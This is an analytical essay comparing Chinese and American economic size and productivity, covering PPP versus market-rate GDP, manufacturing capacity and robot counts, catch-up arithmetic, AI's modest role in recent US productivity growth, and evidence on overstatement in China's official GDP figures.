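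TFP estimates have a basic weakness in their sensitivity to errors in GDP data. If officials overstate GDP growth by one percentage point, and the estimates of labour and capital are right, measured TFP growth is also one point too high. For China in 2024, that error would be two-thirds of measured TFP growth.

### Whether China will keep catching up

The main reason to expect China to catch up further is that it is still far behind. Its firms can raise output by adopting machines, software and methods that already exist elsewhere, which is usually easier than inventing new ones. South Korea did this from a similar starting point. According to the OECD, Korean output per hour rose from 27% of the American level in 1995 to 62% in 2024. Poland's rose from 39% to 62% over the same period.

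China's labor productivity has grown faster than America's in every year since 2013 except 2020, when pandemic job losses temporarily raised the American average, according to *China's Labor Productivity Growth Continues to Outpace US Growth* by ITIF, a Washington think tank. China's research spending also rose from 2.08% of GDP in 2013 to 2.65% in 2023, according to Xia.

The Chinese economist Cai Fang argues that China will soon exhaust its productivity gains, though ITIF disputes this. The evidence on investment supports part of his view. China still invests about 40% of its GDP, as it did in the 2000s, but its growth has halved. Raising annual output by one yuan used to take about four yuan of investment and now takes about eight. The ratio is about the same in the United States, so China has largely lost the high returns that countries with little capital can earn.

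Returns fall because the most useful railways, power plants and factories tend to be built first, and because a larger stock of capital costs more to maintain. Suppose a country invests 40% of GDP and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If its capital stock is worth twice its GDP, the stock grows by 15% a year. If the stock is worth four times GDP, the same investment rate makes it grow by only 5% a year.

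Debt makes it harder for China to respond by investing even more. Chinese households, companies and governments together owe nearly three times the country's GDP, about twice the 2008 ratio. Much of the borrowing paid for housing and local infrastructure that earns too little to repay it. The Economist adds that an ageing population will reduce the savings that finance investment.

Weak demand also lowers China's measured productivity by leaving factories idle. Chinese household spending is only about 40% of GDP, compared with nearly 70% in the United States, and the property slump that began in 2021 made many households more cautious. The average price of Chinese output fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025, a sign that firms could produce more than they could sell. The productivity loss would be temporary if the government found a way to raise consumption.

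In *Danger Zone*, the political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley go further and argue that China's power is already peaking. They relied partly on estimates that TFP was falling, but the newer Penn World Table contradicts those estimates. Even the Conference Board's lower estimates show TFP growing slowly.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China will keep catching up, but more slowly. Output per worker grew 6.6 percentage points a year faster in China than in the United States in 2011–19 and 3.7 points faster in 2020–24, and the Conference Board forecast a difference of 2.9 points for 2025. The IMF's forecasts for 2026 imply a difference closer to 2.5 points, allowing for a shrinking Chinese workforce. A rich country can also fall behind again, as Japan did when its output per hour dropped from 73% of the American level in 2000 to 62% in 2024, according to the OECD.

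### American productivity growth and AI

How fast China catches up also depends on the United States, where productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. U.S. output per hour, excluding farms and government, rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a news report on the bureau's November release.

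The 3.6% in that headline is productivity growth in the third quarter, at an annual rate. Output rose by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. In manufacturing, productivity rose by 0.3%. The national figure will probably be revised up, because the government has since raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Quarterly estimates of productivity growth change a lot. In August, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and by November the estimate was 2.1%. Revisions to hours worked matter as much as revisions to output. In March 2026 the bureau reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

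AI probably explains little of the improvement so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the improvement mostly began before generative AI was widely used, and that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

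The effect appears larger in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Growth in the sector's output per worker has averaged 7.7% since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces 5% to 6% of GDP, so the six points of growth above its average added about 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

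It is unclear whether AI made those workers more productive. Data centres employ few people, so a boom in computing power sales raises the sector's output per worker even if everyone in it works as before. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that company executives increasingly credit AI for efficiency gains on their calls with investors. However, executives also have a reason to impress those investors.

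AI's effect on investment is easier to see. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and all business investment at 12.7%. In growth accounting, this equipment first appears as IT capital. It raises TFP only if firms gain more from it than its cost would suggest.

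### How long it takes to halve the gap

China's output per worker is 71 percentage points below the American level. Halving that gap means rising from 29% to 64.5%. If China's productivity grows faster than America's by a constant g each year, the time this takes is

years = ln(64.5 ÷ 29) ÷ g ≈ 0.80 ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a decimal, so that two percentage points is 0.02.

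| China's lead in annual growth | Years to reach 50% of the US level | Years to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 54 | 80 |
| 2 points | 27 | 40 |
| 3 points | 18 | 27 |
| 4 points | 14 | 20 |

With its shrinking workforce, China would need 50% of US output per worker to match total US output in 2075. It would reach that level if its output per worker grew just over one percentage point a year faster than the US's from 2024.

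Small changes in growth make a large difference to how long China takes to catch up. If China's output per worker grows three percentage points a year faster than America's, China halves the gap in 27 years. If American growth is 0.7 points higher, matching its rise after 2019, and Chinese growth stays the same, halving the gap takes 35 years. South Korea's growth in output per hour had an average lead of 2.8 points, and the country took 29 years to close almost half of its gap.

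A constant growth lead is optimistic, because countries usually slow down as they catch up. The Harvard economist Robert Barro has found that countries with similar institutions and policies tend to close about 2% of the remaining gap each year, measured in logarithms. At that rate, China's growth lead would start at about 2.5 percentage points, close to its present level, and shrink each year. Halving the percentage gap would take 52 years, compared with 32 if the lead stayed at 2.5 points.

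The gap in output per worker is still growing in dollars. The Conference Board's forecasts for 2025 imply an increase in annual output per worker of about $2,300 in China and $2,800 in the United States. The American increase is larger because American output per worker starts from a much higher level. At those growth rates, the dollar gap would begin to shrink only once Chinese output per worker passed about 36% of the American level.

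## Market prices, purchasing power and physical output

The two economies rank differently at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity (PPP), and comparing physical output gives a third result. Chinese mills, for example, make about 12 times as much steel as American ones. All three comparisons can be right because they measure different things, and each suits a different purpose.

| Measure | China relative to the US | Best suited to | Main weakness |
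|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | 0.66 times | Imports, foreign debts, buying foreign companies | Changes with the currency |
| GDP at PPP, 2026 | 1.37 times | Total volume of output, living standards | Relies on price surveys and judgements of quality |
| Vehicles made, 2024 | about 3 times | Supply of vehicles | Treats a small car and a lorry as equal |
| Steel made, 2024 | about 12 times | Supply of steel | Treats every tonne as equal |

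### A two-good example

Suppose two countries produce only cars and haircuts, and the exchange rate is 7 yuan to the dollar. Cars cost the same in both countries because dealers can ship them wherever the price is higher. Haircuts can't be shipped, and they cost a fifth as much in the poorer country.

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Cars made | 100 | 80 |
| Haircuts given | 100,000 | 200,000 |
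| Price of a car | $20,000 | 140,000 yuan ($20,000) |
| Price of a haircut | $20 | 28 yuan ($4) |
| GDP at the market rate | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |
| GDP at the richer country's prices | $4.0 million | $5.6 million |
| GDP at the poorer country's prices | 16.8 million yuan | 16.8 million yuan |

At the market exchange rate, the poorer country's economy is 60% as large as the richer one's. At the richer country's prices it is 140% as large, because each of its 200,000 haircuts is valued at $20 instead of $4. At the poorer country's prices the two economies are the same size. Physical counts give no overall ranking, since the richer country makes more cars and the poorer one provides more haircuts.

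Either country's prices can legitimately be used to value both countries' output, but a country's output looks larger at the other's prices because people buy more of what is cheap at home. Statisticians therefore usually take the geometric mean of the two results, here √(1.4 × 1.0), or 118%. This reverses the ranking at the market exchange rate, although neither country's physical output has changed.

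Haircuts are cheaper in the poorer country because wages are lower there. A barber gives about the same number of haircuts a day in either country, but a car worker in the richer country might make five times as many cars and earn five times as much. Barbershops in the richer country must pay enough to keep barbers from leaving for the car factory, so haircuts cost more there. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect, after Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson, who both described it in 1964. It applies to most work that people do locally, including teaching, nursing and construction.

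### How statisticians price a common basket

The commonly used PPP rates come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a worldwide price survey that the World Bank coordinates. Its latest completed round covers 176 economies and the year 2021. Statisticians first agree on a detailed list of products, so that everyone prices a bag of rice or a washing machine of the same size and quality. They then collect local prices, average the price ratios within narrow categories, and weight the categories by how much each country spends on them.

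For two countries, the calculation is

PPP = √[ Σ wᵢ(US) × (pᵢ(China) ÷ pᵢ(US)) ÷ Σ wᵢ(China) × (pᵢ(US) ÷ pᵢ(China)) ]

Here pᵢ is the price of category i in local currency, and wᵢ is its share of spending in the country named in brackets. In the example above, the richer country's weights give 4.2 yuan to the dollar and the poorer country's give 3.0. The PPP rate is √(4.2 × 3.0), or about 3.55. The ICP extends this method to 176 economies so that the rates are consistent across every pair of countries.

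In China, surveyors visited about 16,000 shops and other outlets in 31 provinces and regions, according to the National Statistical Society of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* (2024). They collected prices for more than 1,000 items, including machinery, construction, rents and government salaries. The resulting PPP rate was 3.99 yuan to the dollar, compared with a market rate of about 6.45. China's GDP was therefore $28.8 trillion at PPP and $17.8 trillion at the market rate, compared with $23.6 trillion for the United States.

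The Economist publishes a simpler version of the same calculation using one product, the Big Mac. In 2024 the result was 4.39 yuan to the dollar, not far from the ICP's rate.

Some categories are hard to price. Governments don't sell policing or state schooling, so statisticians compare the salaries of officials and teachers and make a rough correction for productivity. If that correction is too small, low Chinese salaries make Chinese public services look larger than they are. Housing is also hard to price because flats differ so much. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program 2021 Global Highlights* reports that Asian countries switched to estimates based on actual rents and housing data for the 2021 round. It also applies the new method to the 2017 results.

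China's National Statistical Society is wary of the PPP total. It argues that differences in quality distort the price ratios, and that cheap construction and services greatly enlarge the measured size of developing economies. The quality problem is real, but PPP is meant to count cheap services at common prices. China also has a reason to play down its size, since it presents itself as a developing country in trade and climate talks.

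The ICP results also show that China's economy was larger than that of the United States at PPP in 2021 because China invested more. China accounted for 30% of the world's investment and the United States for 13%. Household consumption was lower in China, at $13.1 trillion, including health care and schooling provided by the state. That was about 75% of the American total of about $17.5 trillion.

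### How revisions have moved China's level

Successive ICP rounds have changed China's position a good deal.

| Year measured | China's GDP at PPP relative to the US |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 43% |
| 2011 | 87% |
| 2017, as first published | 100.5% |
| 2017, revised | 105% |
| 2021 | 122% |

The 2005 round was the first in which China took full part. It cut the World Bank's estimate of Chinese GDP at PPP by about 40%, because earlier estimates had relied on old and partial price data. *Who Shrunk China?* (Feenstra, Ma and colleagues, 2012) attributes the drop to several causes, including the collection of prices mainly in cities, where they are higher than in the countryside. Part of the rise between 2005 and 2011 therefore reflects better price data, and the rest reflects China's rapid growth.

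The 2017 results first put China at $19.617 trillion and the United States at $19.519 trillion, the Daily Maverick reported, a difference of 0.5% and effectively a tie. The OECD (2024), which runs part of the ICP, warns against reading much into small differences because both the prices and the national accounts are uncertain.

China's lead was much larger in 2021 than in 2017. At the estimated PPP rate of 3.99 yuan to the dollar, its output of 115 trillion yuan was 22% larger than American GDP. The two would have been equal only at a rate of 4.87. Most of the increase in the lead came from China's faster growth. By official figures, China's economy grew about 25% in those four years and America's about 10%, enough to raise China's GDP from 105% of America's to about 120%.

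The Penn World Table uses the ICP's prices, and its estimates changed too. For 2019, version 10.01 put Chinese GDP at $20.26 trillion, 2% below American GDP of $20.60 trillion, according to FRED Trends' *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for China* and the matching American series. Version 11.0 puts China 9% ahead for the same year, with $25.2 trillion against $23.1 trillion, according to FRED's *Expenditure-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities for China* and its American counterpart.

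The older version gives dollar amounts in 2017 prices and the newer one in 2021 prices, so only the ratios are comparable. The older pair measures GDP from production and the newer pair from spending, but in version 11.0 the two measures differ by less than 2% for China in 2019, according to FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for China*.

Version 11.0 raised China's level partly because it includes the new ICP prices. It also replaced an independent GDP series with official data, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0 is published* (2025). The independent series came largely from the economist Harry Wu, who built its industrial part from quantities of more than a hundred commodities, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. The Economist points out that such quantities capture less of China's output as its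 products become more sophisticated.

Estimates of China's lead still vary by database. Version 11.0 puts it at 19% for 2023. NationStat's *GDP, PPP (constant 2021 international $)* lists $33.6 trillion for China and $25.7 trillion for the United States in 2024, a lead of 31%, and the Conference Board's figures imply 28%. One year of faster Chinese growth explains only about two percentage points of the difference.

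### Prices since 2021

PPP figures for 2026 still depend on prices from 2021. Between rounds, the World Bank updates each PPP rate using relative inflation:

PPP now = PPP in 2021 × (Chinese prices now ÷ Chinese prices in 2021) ÷ (US prices now ÷ US prices in 2021)

American prices rose by about 17% from 2021 to 2025, while Chinese prices were roughly flat. The PPP rate therefore fell from 3.99 to about 3.4 yuan per dollar. Over the same years, the yuan weakened at market rates from about 6.45 to 7.2 per dollar. As a result, a dollar converted to yuan in 2025 bought about 2.1 times as much in China as it would have in the United States (7.2 divided by 3.4), up from 1.6 times in 2021.

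Between 2021 and 2026, China's GDP fell from 76% to 66% of US GDP at market exchange rates but rose from 122% to 137% at purchasing power parity (PPP). The two measures moved in opposite directions because the volume of Chinese output grew faster than that of American output, while its price in dollars fell relative to American prices.

Over the longer term, however, Chinese prices rose in dollar terms. FRED's *Price level of Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities* compares them with American prices in 2021. They tripled from 20% of that level in 2000 to 62% in 2021, then slipped to 58% in 2023. Rising wages and a stronger yuan explain much of the increase, as the Balassa–Samuelson effect predicts for a country catching up with richer ones.

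### Choosing a conversion rate

Most large projects combine local labour with goods bought at world prices, so neither rate suits them perfectly. If both countries spend the same share of GDP on a project, and a share m of the money goes on imports or other goods at world prices, then roughly

China's real spending relative to the US = 0.66 × m + 1.37 × (1 − m)

For a railway built almost entirely with local labour and materials, m might be 0.1, and China's spending would be worth 1.3 times America's. For a fleet of imported aircraft, m might be 0.9, and China's spending would be worth about 0.73 times America's. The two countries' spending is worth the same when m is about 0.52, so China gets more than America from the same share of GDP as long as it buys at least half of what it needs at local prices.

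The formula is only a rough guide, because top engineers and advanced machine tools cost much closer to the American price than haircuts do.

### Manufacturing capacity

China's lead is clearest in manufacturing. In the table below, the value-added figures come from Shan's *Unraveling China's Productivity Paradox* (2025), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai by the chairman of a Hong Kong private equity firm. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, and the investment figures are McKinsey estimates reported by ITIF.

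| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added at market rates, 2023 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Share of world manufacturing value added | about 30% | about 18% | 1.6 |
| Factory workers, 2024 | about 122 million | about 13 million | 9.6 |
| Industrial robots in use, end of 2024 | 2.03 million | 0.39 million | 5.2 |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 | 0.5 |
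| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 10,100 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 2.3 |
| Productive investment at PPP, 2024 | $11.9 trillion | $5.1 trillion | 2.3 |
| The same, after depreciation | $8.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 8 |

Value added per factory worker is about $227,000 in the United States and $38,500 in China, or 17% of the American figure. But China has 9.6 times as many factory workers, so it needs only about 10% of American productivity to match US manufacturing value added. China's manufacturing sector is therefore much larger, even at market rates.

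#### Robots and the factory workforce

The workforce figures come from dividing each country's robot stock by its robot density (robots per 10,000 factory workers). For the United States this gives 12.8 million workers, which matches official employment data. The Chinese figure is less certain because the Federation recently changed it drastically.

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), published in September 2025, put China's robot density at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the third highest in the world. In April 2026, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put it at 166, which ranked 22nd. The figure fell because the Federation had adopted new employment data from China's statistics bureau, which raised the implied number of factory workers from about 36 million to 122 million while the robot stock stayed the same. The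 older count probably covered only formal employees of larger urban firms.

World figures are consistent with this explanation. The Federation also lowered its figure for world robot density from 177 to 132, which implies that it counted about 90 million more factory workers worldwide. The change in China's count accounts for 86 million of them.

China's robot density is about half of America's, but many claims about Chinese automation predate the correction. Shan, for example, states that China's density is 50% higher than America's. Jeff Burnstein, president of an American automation trade group, expects China to advance quickly (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). China's density rose by 17% in 2024 and North America's by 4%. At those rates China would match the United States in about 2030.

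China's robot stock is already far larger than that of the United States. It stood at 2,027,000 at the end of 2024 (China Daily, 2025), and the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that Chinese factories installed another 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of installations worldwide. Allowing for retired machines, China probably ended 2025 with about 2.3 million of the world's 5 million factory robots.

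Per factory worker, however, the two countries installed robots at almost the same rate in 2025, about 29 per 10,000 workers in China and 30 in the United States. China's density is rising faster mainly because its robots are newer, so fewer need replacing.

#### Electricity and investment

China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses nearly two-thirds of China's electricity but only about a quarter of America's, so Chinese industry uses about six times as much as American industry. Part of the gap is due to China's concentration on steel, aluminium, cement and chemicals, which need a lot of energy for each dollar of value added. China's generation grew by about 600 TWh in 2024, roughly a seventh of annual US generation.

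Investment figures show how fast each country is adding to its capacity. McKinsey's measure of productive investment covers machinery, infrastructure, commercial buildings, software and research, but not housing. In 2024 China invested 31% of its GDP in these assets and the United States invested 17%. Chinese investment was 2.3 times as large as American investment at PPP, but only about 1.1 times as large at market rates. The market-rate comparison is better for equipment that both countries buy at world prices.

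China's lead is much larger after subtracting depreciation, the value that existing buildings and machines lose each year. McKinsey estimates that depreciation offsets about 80% of productive investment in the United States and 26% in China. ITIF attributes the difference to China's newer infrastructure. American firms also spend more of their money on software and computers, which lose value within a few years.

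Net investment measures additions to a country's capital at cost. Returns on Chinese investment have fallen so far that China's eight-to-one lead doesn't mean its capacity is growing eight times as fast as America's. The figures are for 2024, so they exclude much of the recent surge in American spending on data centres.

### Physical output per worker in five industries

Shan argues that value added greatly understates how productive Chinese factories are. He used data for 2023 and 2024 to compare output per worker in five industries whose products can be counted or weighed. For most of them, he took output and headcount from the annual reports of listed companies, and for solar modules he used figures for the whole industry. He left out firms like Apple and Nvidia that design products and pay other manufacturers to make them.

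| Industry | What Shan compared | Physical output per worker, China ÷ US | Value added per worker at market rates, China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Integrated mills, which make steel from iron ore | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Electric vehicles | Tesla's plants in Shanghai and California | 2.4 | 2 |
| Solar modules | Whole industry, in watts | 3 in 2023, 2 in 2024 | 1.8 in 2023, about 1 in 2024 |
| Cement | Listed companies | slightly above 1 | 0.28 to 0.5 |
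| Shipbuilding | Listed companies | about 3 | about 1 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The shipbuilding figures are the approximate values that Shan's averages imply, if he gave each industry equal weight.

Tesla's Shanghai and California plants are the closest match because both make the Model 3 and Model Y. In 2024 the Shanghai plant made about one million cars with 20,000 workers, or 50 per worker, while the California plant made 464,000 with 22,000 workers, or 21 per worker. Shanghai workers earned 17% to 18% as much as their American colleagues, so labour cost per car was about 7% of the Californian level. The comparison is imperfect because the California plant is older and also made the larger Model S and Model X.

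Shan's steel comparison leaves out the mini-mills that melt down scrap, which make two-thirds of American steel. This keeps the production process the same for both countries, but mini-mills need fewer workers per tonne. The 3.2 ratio therefore compares most of China's industry with the less productive third of America's.

Shipbuilding is the hardest industry to compare between the two countries. America's large listed shipbuilders mainly build warships and submarines, which take far more labour per tonne than the bulk carriers and container ships that dominate Chinese production.

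Shan's ratios are per worker, and Chinese employees work longer hours than American ones. If Chinese factory workers work 20% more hours, China's average advantage of 2.4 times per worker would be 2.0 times per hour.

#### Why value added gives a lower figure

Value added per worker is physical output per worker multiplied by value added per unit. A Chinese steelworker makes 3.2 times as many tonnes as an American one, but each tonne adds about 38% as much value, so value added per worker is about 1.2 times the American level. Shan attributes much of the gap in value added per tonne to American tariffs, which he estimates keep US steel prices 75% above international levels. Cement costs $148 a tonne in the United States and $55 in China.

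Physical output is the better measure of production for these industries. A tariff that raises the price of American steel increases value added per worker without increasing the amount of steel produced. Steel output per hour worked in the United States has fallen by 32% since 2017, according to Shan.

Shan goes further and argues that price gaps for manufactured goods in general are far larger than the economy-wide average. His examples don't establish this, because trade barriers keep most Chinese steel and electric cars out of the United States and cement is expensive to ship. He also cites a cancer drug that costs $280 a dose in China and $8,892 in the United States, but drug prices depend heavily on patents, insurers and government bargaining. Goods that trade freely, such as clothing and ordinary machinery, should have smaller price gaps than services.

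His other objection is that American statisticians count "factoryless" producers like Apple as manufacturers, and that 30% to 40% of American manufacturing value added comes from work outsourced abroad. This is doubtful. The US government planned to reclassify such firms as manufacturers but announced in 2014 that it would not go ahead as scheduled, although some still appear in the manufacturing data. GDP also excludes the value that foreign contractors add, so subtracting all outsourced work removes some of it twice.

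Even with Shan's full correction, the average Chinese factory worker produces much less than the average American one. The outsourcing correction reduces American value added by 30% to 40% and China's by the $200 billion to $300 billion that Shan estimates it outsources. This raises China's value added per worker from 17% to about 25% of the American level. If comparable goods also cost half as much in China, the figure would be about 50%. Without the outsourcing correction, Chinese goods would have to cost about a sixth as much as equivalent American goods for workers in the two countries to be equally productive.

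#### How far five industries can stand for the whole

Applying Shan's averages to all of manufacturing gives an impossible result. If 9.6 times as many Chinese workers each produced 1.2 times as much value added as an American worker, Chinese manufacturing would be worth about $33 trillion a year at market rates. The actual figure is $4.7 trillion, and all the world's manufacturing is worth about $16 trillion. Cutting the American value-added figure by 40% would still leave a Chinese total of about $20 trillion.

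The five industries are unusual, and they probably employ fewer than a tenth of China's factory workers. Listed companies tend to be larger and better equipped than the workshops where many other Chinese workers make furniture, clothing, toys or metal parts. The selection also leaves out aircraft, medical devices and other industries in which American firms are strong, partly because unit counts would mean little there.

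Shan's comparison is still good evidence about the best Chinese plants. Tesla's figures show that a factory in China can match or exceed an American one when it has modern equipment, a good design and enough orders. The low national average therefore comes largely from differences between firms and industries, and China could raise it by moving workers and capital to its better factories. It has done this only in part, since according to Xia, just 8 of 31 Chinese manufacturing industries both raised their productivity growth and gained a larger share of workers between 2018 and 2023.

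## Errors and omissions in official GDP figures

Official figures probably overstate China's growth and slightly understate America's. The Chinese government reported growth of about 5% for 2025, while independent estimates range from about 2.5% to 5%. US figures understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year because they omit most of the value that Nvidia adds to its chips. Neither error changes which economy is larger at market exchange rates. At PPP, China would lose its lead only if several of the most pessimistic estimates were all correct.

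### How errors enter the Chinese figures

Local officials collect much of the data behind Chinese GDP, and their superiors reward them for meeting growth and investment targets. Local statistical bureaus formally belong to the national statistics bureau, but local governments fund them and decide who gets promoted. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen et al., 2019) found that after the mid-2000s the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5% more than national GDP.

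China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that provinces exaggerate their GDP. It calculates national GDP separately, using surveys of firms, economic censuses and customs records, and since 2019 it has calculated provincial GDP as well. But it still relies on data that firms and officials report locally, so the accuracy of the national figure depends on how well the bureau corrects those data.

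Investment is the easiest part of GDP to exaggerate. Officials report it project by project, nobody audits the reports, and the amounts need not match any company's accounts. In 2016 the provinces' combined investment figures exceeded the national figure by about 13% of GDP. Their combined consumption figures, which come from household surveys, closely matched the national consumption figure.

Price indexes are another source of error. Statisticians first measure GDP in current prices (nominal GDP) and then remove inflation with a price index called the GDP deflator:

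real growth ≈ nominal growth − change in the deflator

In 2025 China's nominal GDP grew by about 4% and the official deflator fell by about 1%, which gives real growth of 5%. If prices had actually been flat, real growth would have been 4%.

Adjusting value added for inflation using output prices alone can misstate growth, even when the price data are correct. Suppose a factory buys inputs for 60 yuan and sells its output for 100, so its value added is 40. The next year it uses the same inputs and makes the same output, but input prices fall by 10% and output prices by 5%. Its value added is now 95 − 54 = 41 yuan. Dividing that by the output price index of 0.95 gives 43.2, so the factory seems to have grown by 8% although its production hasn't changed. Adjusting outputs and inputs separately gives the right answer, but it requires far more price data, and China's statisticians have long used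 the simpler method for most of industry. When input prices rise faster than output prices, the simpler method understates growth.

### Tax records

Chen and colleagues tested the official figures against value-added tax data. Until 2018, most Chinese industrial firms paid 17% of their value added, and tax authorities used a computer network to check each firm's purchases against its suppliers' sales. Local governments had no reason to inflate these payments, because most of the money went to the central government.

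If the tax rate and the level of evasion stay the same, tax revenue should grow as fast as industrial output. Between 2009 and 2016, revenue from industry grew by 5.3% a year and official industrial GDP by 8.7%, both in current prices. Industry was about a third of the economy, so the 3.4-point difference implies that GDP growth was overstated by 1.1 points a year. Similar corrections for shops, wholesalers and construction raise the overstatement to 1.8 points a year for 2010–16. Adjusting the corrected figures for inflation with official price indexes implies that official real GDP in 2016 was about 13% too high.

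Chen and colleagues also estimated how each province's industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight, trade, tax revenue and night-time light before 2008, then used that relationship to predict later output. Nominal GDP growth based on these predictions was 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points below the official rate in 2014–16.

Revisions by two provinces provide a partial check on the tax method. After corruption investigators accused local leaders of inflating GDP, Liaoning cut its figure by about 22% and Inner Mongolia by about 11%. The tax method had estimated overstatements of 9% in Liaoning and 15% in Inner Mongolia. It correctly identified both provinces as overstating GDP, but its estimates of the amounts were well off.

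The main weakness of this test is that tax reforms could also have made revenue lag behind output, without any false reporting. From 2009 firms could deduct spending on equipment, and between 2012 and 2016 they gained deductions for more services. The study starts its correction in 2010 to avoid the first change and estimates that the second had little effect. If the second had a larger effect, GDP was overstated by less than the study estimates.

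### Night-time light

The night-time light that satellites record from a country rises with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared this light with reported GDP. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, which implies that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. At that rate, China's reported growth of 5% would correspond to true growth of about 3.7%.

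Autocracies might emit less light per unit of output for other reasons, such as having different industries. Martinez adjusted for many such differences and also found a larger gap where governments had more reason to exaggerate. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, he adds that the excess growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. It does not appear in trade, where other countries' records would expose it. The Chinese provinces also exaggerated investment most.

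The 35% is an average for autocracies, however. *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017) used night lights to estimate growth in China alone since 2012. Its estimate was never appreciably lower than the official rate and was higher in many years. Night lights are therefore weak evidence about how much China exaggerates its growth, although they are good evidence that autocracies in general do so.

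### Spending data

The lowest current estimates of China's GDP growth come from Rhodium Group, a New York research firm that adds up growth in each type of spending. *China's Economy* (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025) puts growth in 2025 at 2.5% to 3.0%.

| Contribution to growth in 2025, percentage points | Official, first three quarters | Rhodium, full year |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
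| Government consumption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GDP growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

China publishes only a combined figure for consumption, so the split in the official column is Rhodium's estimate.

Investment accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. China's monthly fixed-asset investment series fell 11% in July–November 2025 compared with a year earlier, and builders were starting less than a quarter as much new property as at the 2021 peak. Yet official GDP showed investment adding to growth. The statistics bureau has pointed out that the two measures of investment are defined differently, but Rosen and colleagues doubt that this explains so large a gap.

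The monthly investment series is an unreliable basis for a low estimate because local officials exaggerated it the most in the past. In December 2025 the *People's Daily* quoted Xi Jinping telling officials to stop inflating growth. More honest reporting would lower the series even if actual investment had not fallen. Rhodium itself doubts the data because the drop is so steep. Still, the property slump and record-low credit growth make it likely that investment was weaker than official GDP implies.

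Rosen and colleagues also argue that no economy has ever recorded 5% growth during years of persistent deflation. The United States came close in the late nineteenth century, when output grew by about 4% a year while prices fell. Deflation alone also does not show that official real growth is too high. If prices have fallen further than official figures show, as Rhodium suspects for housing, the same nominal growth implies higher real growth. Rhodium's estimate can therefore be right only if nominal output is overstated too.

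Rhodium estimates that China's economy shrank in 2022, when the official growth rate was 3%, and grew by 1.5% to 2.0% in 2023 and 2.4% to 2.8% in 2024. It forecast growth of 1.0% to 2.5% for 2026. The official growth rate for the first three quarters of that year was 4.6%, according to China Daily's *Real growth story unfolds beyond aggregate numbers* (2026).

Few economists inside China can publish such estimates. The Straits Times' *Top China economist who questioned official GDP data dies at age 54* (2026) recounts that Gao Shanwen, who had advised senior officials, was disciplined for suggesting in 2024 that growth was probably averaging about 2%. The government probably has no accurate secret figure. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025) argues that compiling a second full set of accounts would be too much work, so leaders may know that growth is slower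 than reported without knowing by how much.

### Alternative indicators

Economists at the US Federal Reserve disagree with Rhodium. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to estimate China's growth from the movement shared by many data series, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' exports to China. The estimate has closely followed official GDP growth since 2020 and was around 5% in late 2024. Strong exports and manufacturing made up for weak consumption and housing.

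Before the pandemic, the Fed indicator and official growth figures often diverged. The indicator shows growth falling by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovering, while official growth barely moved. Officials seem to have smoothed the figures in those years, which hides slumps but does not necessarily overstate average growth.

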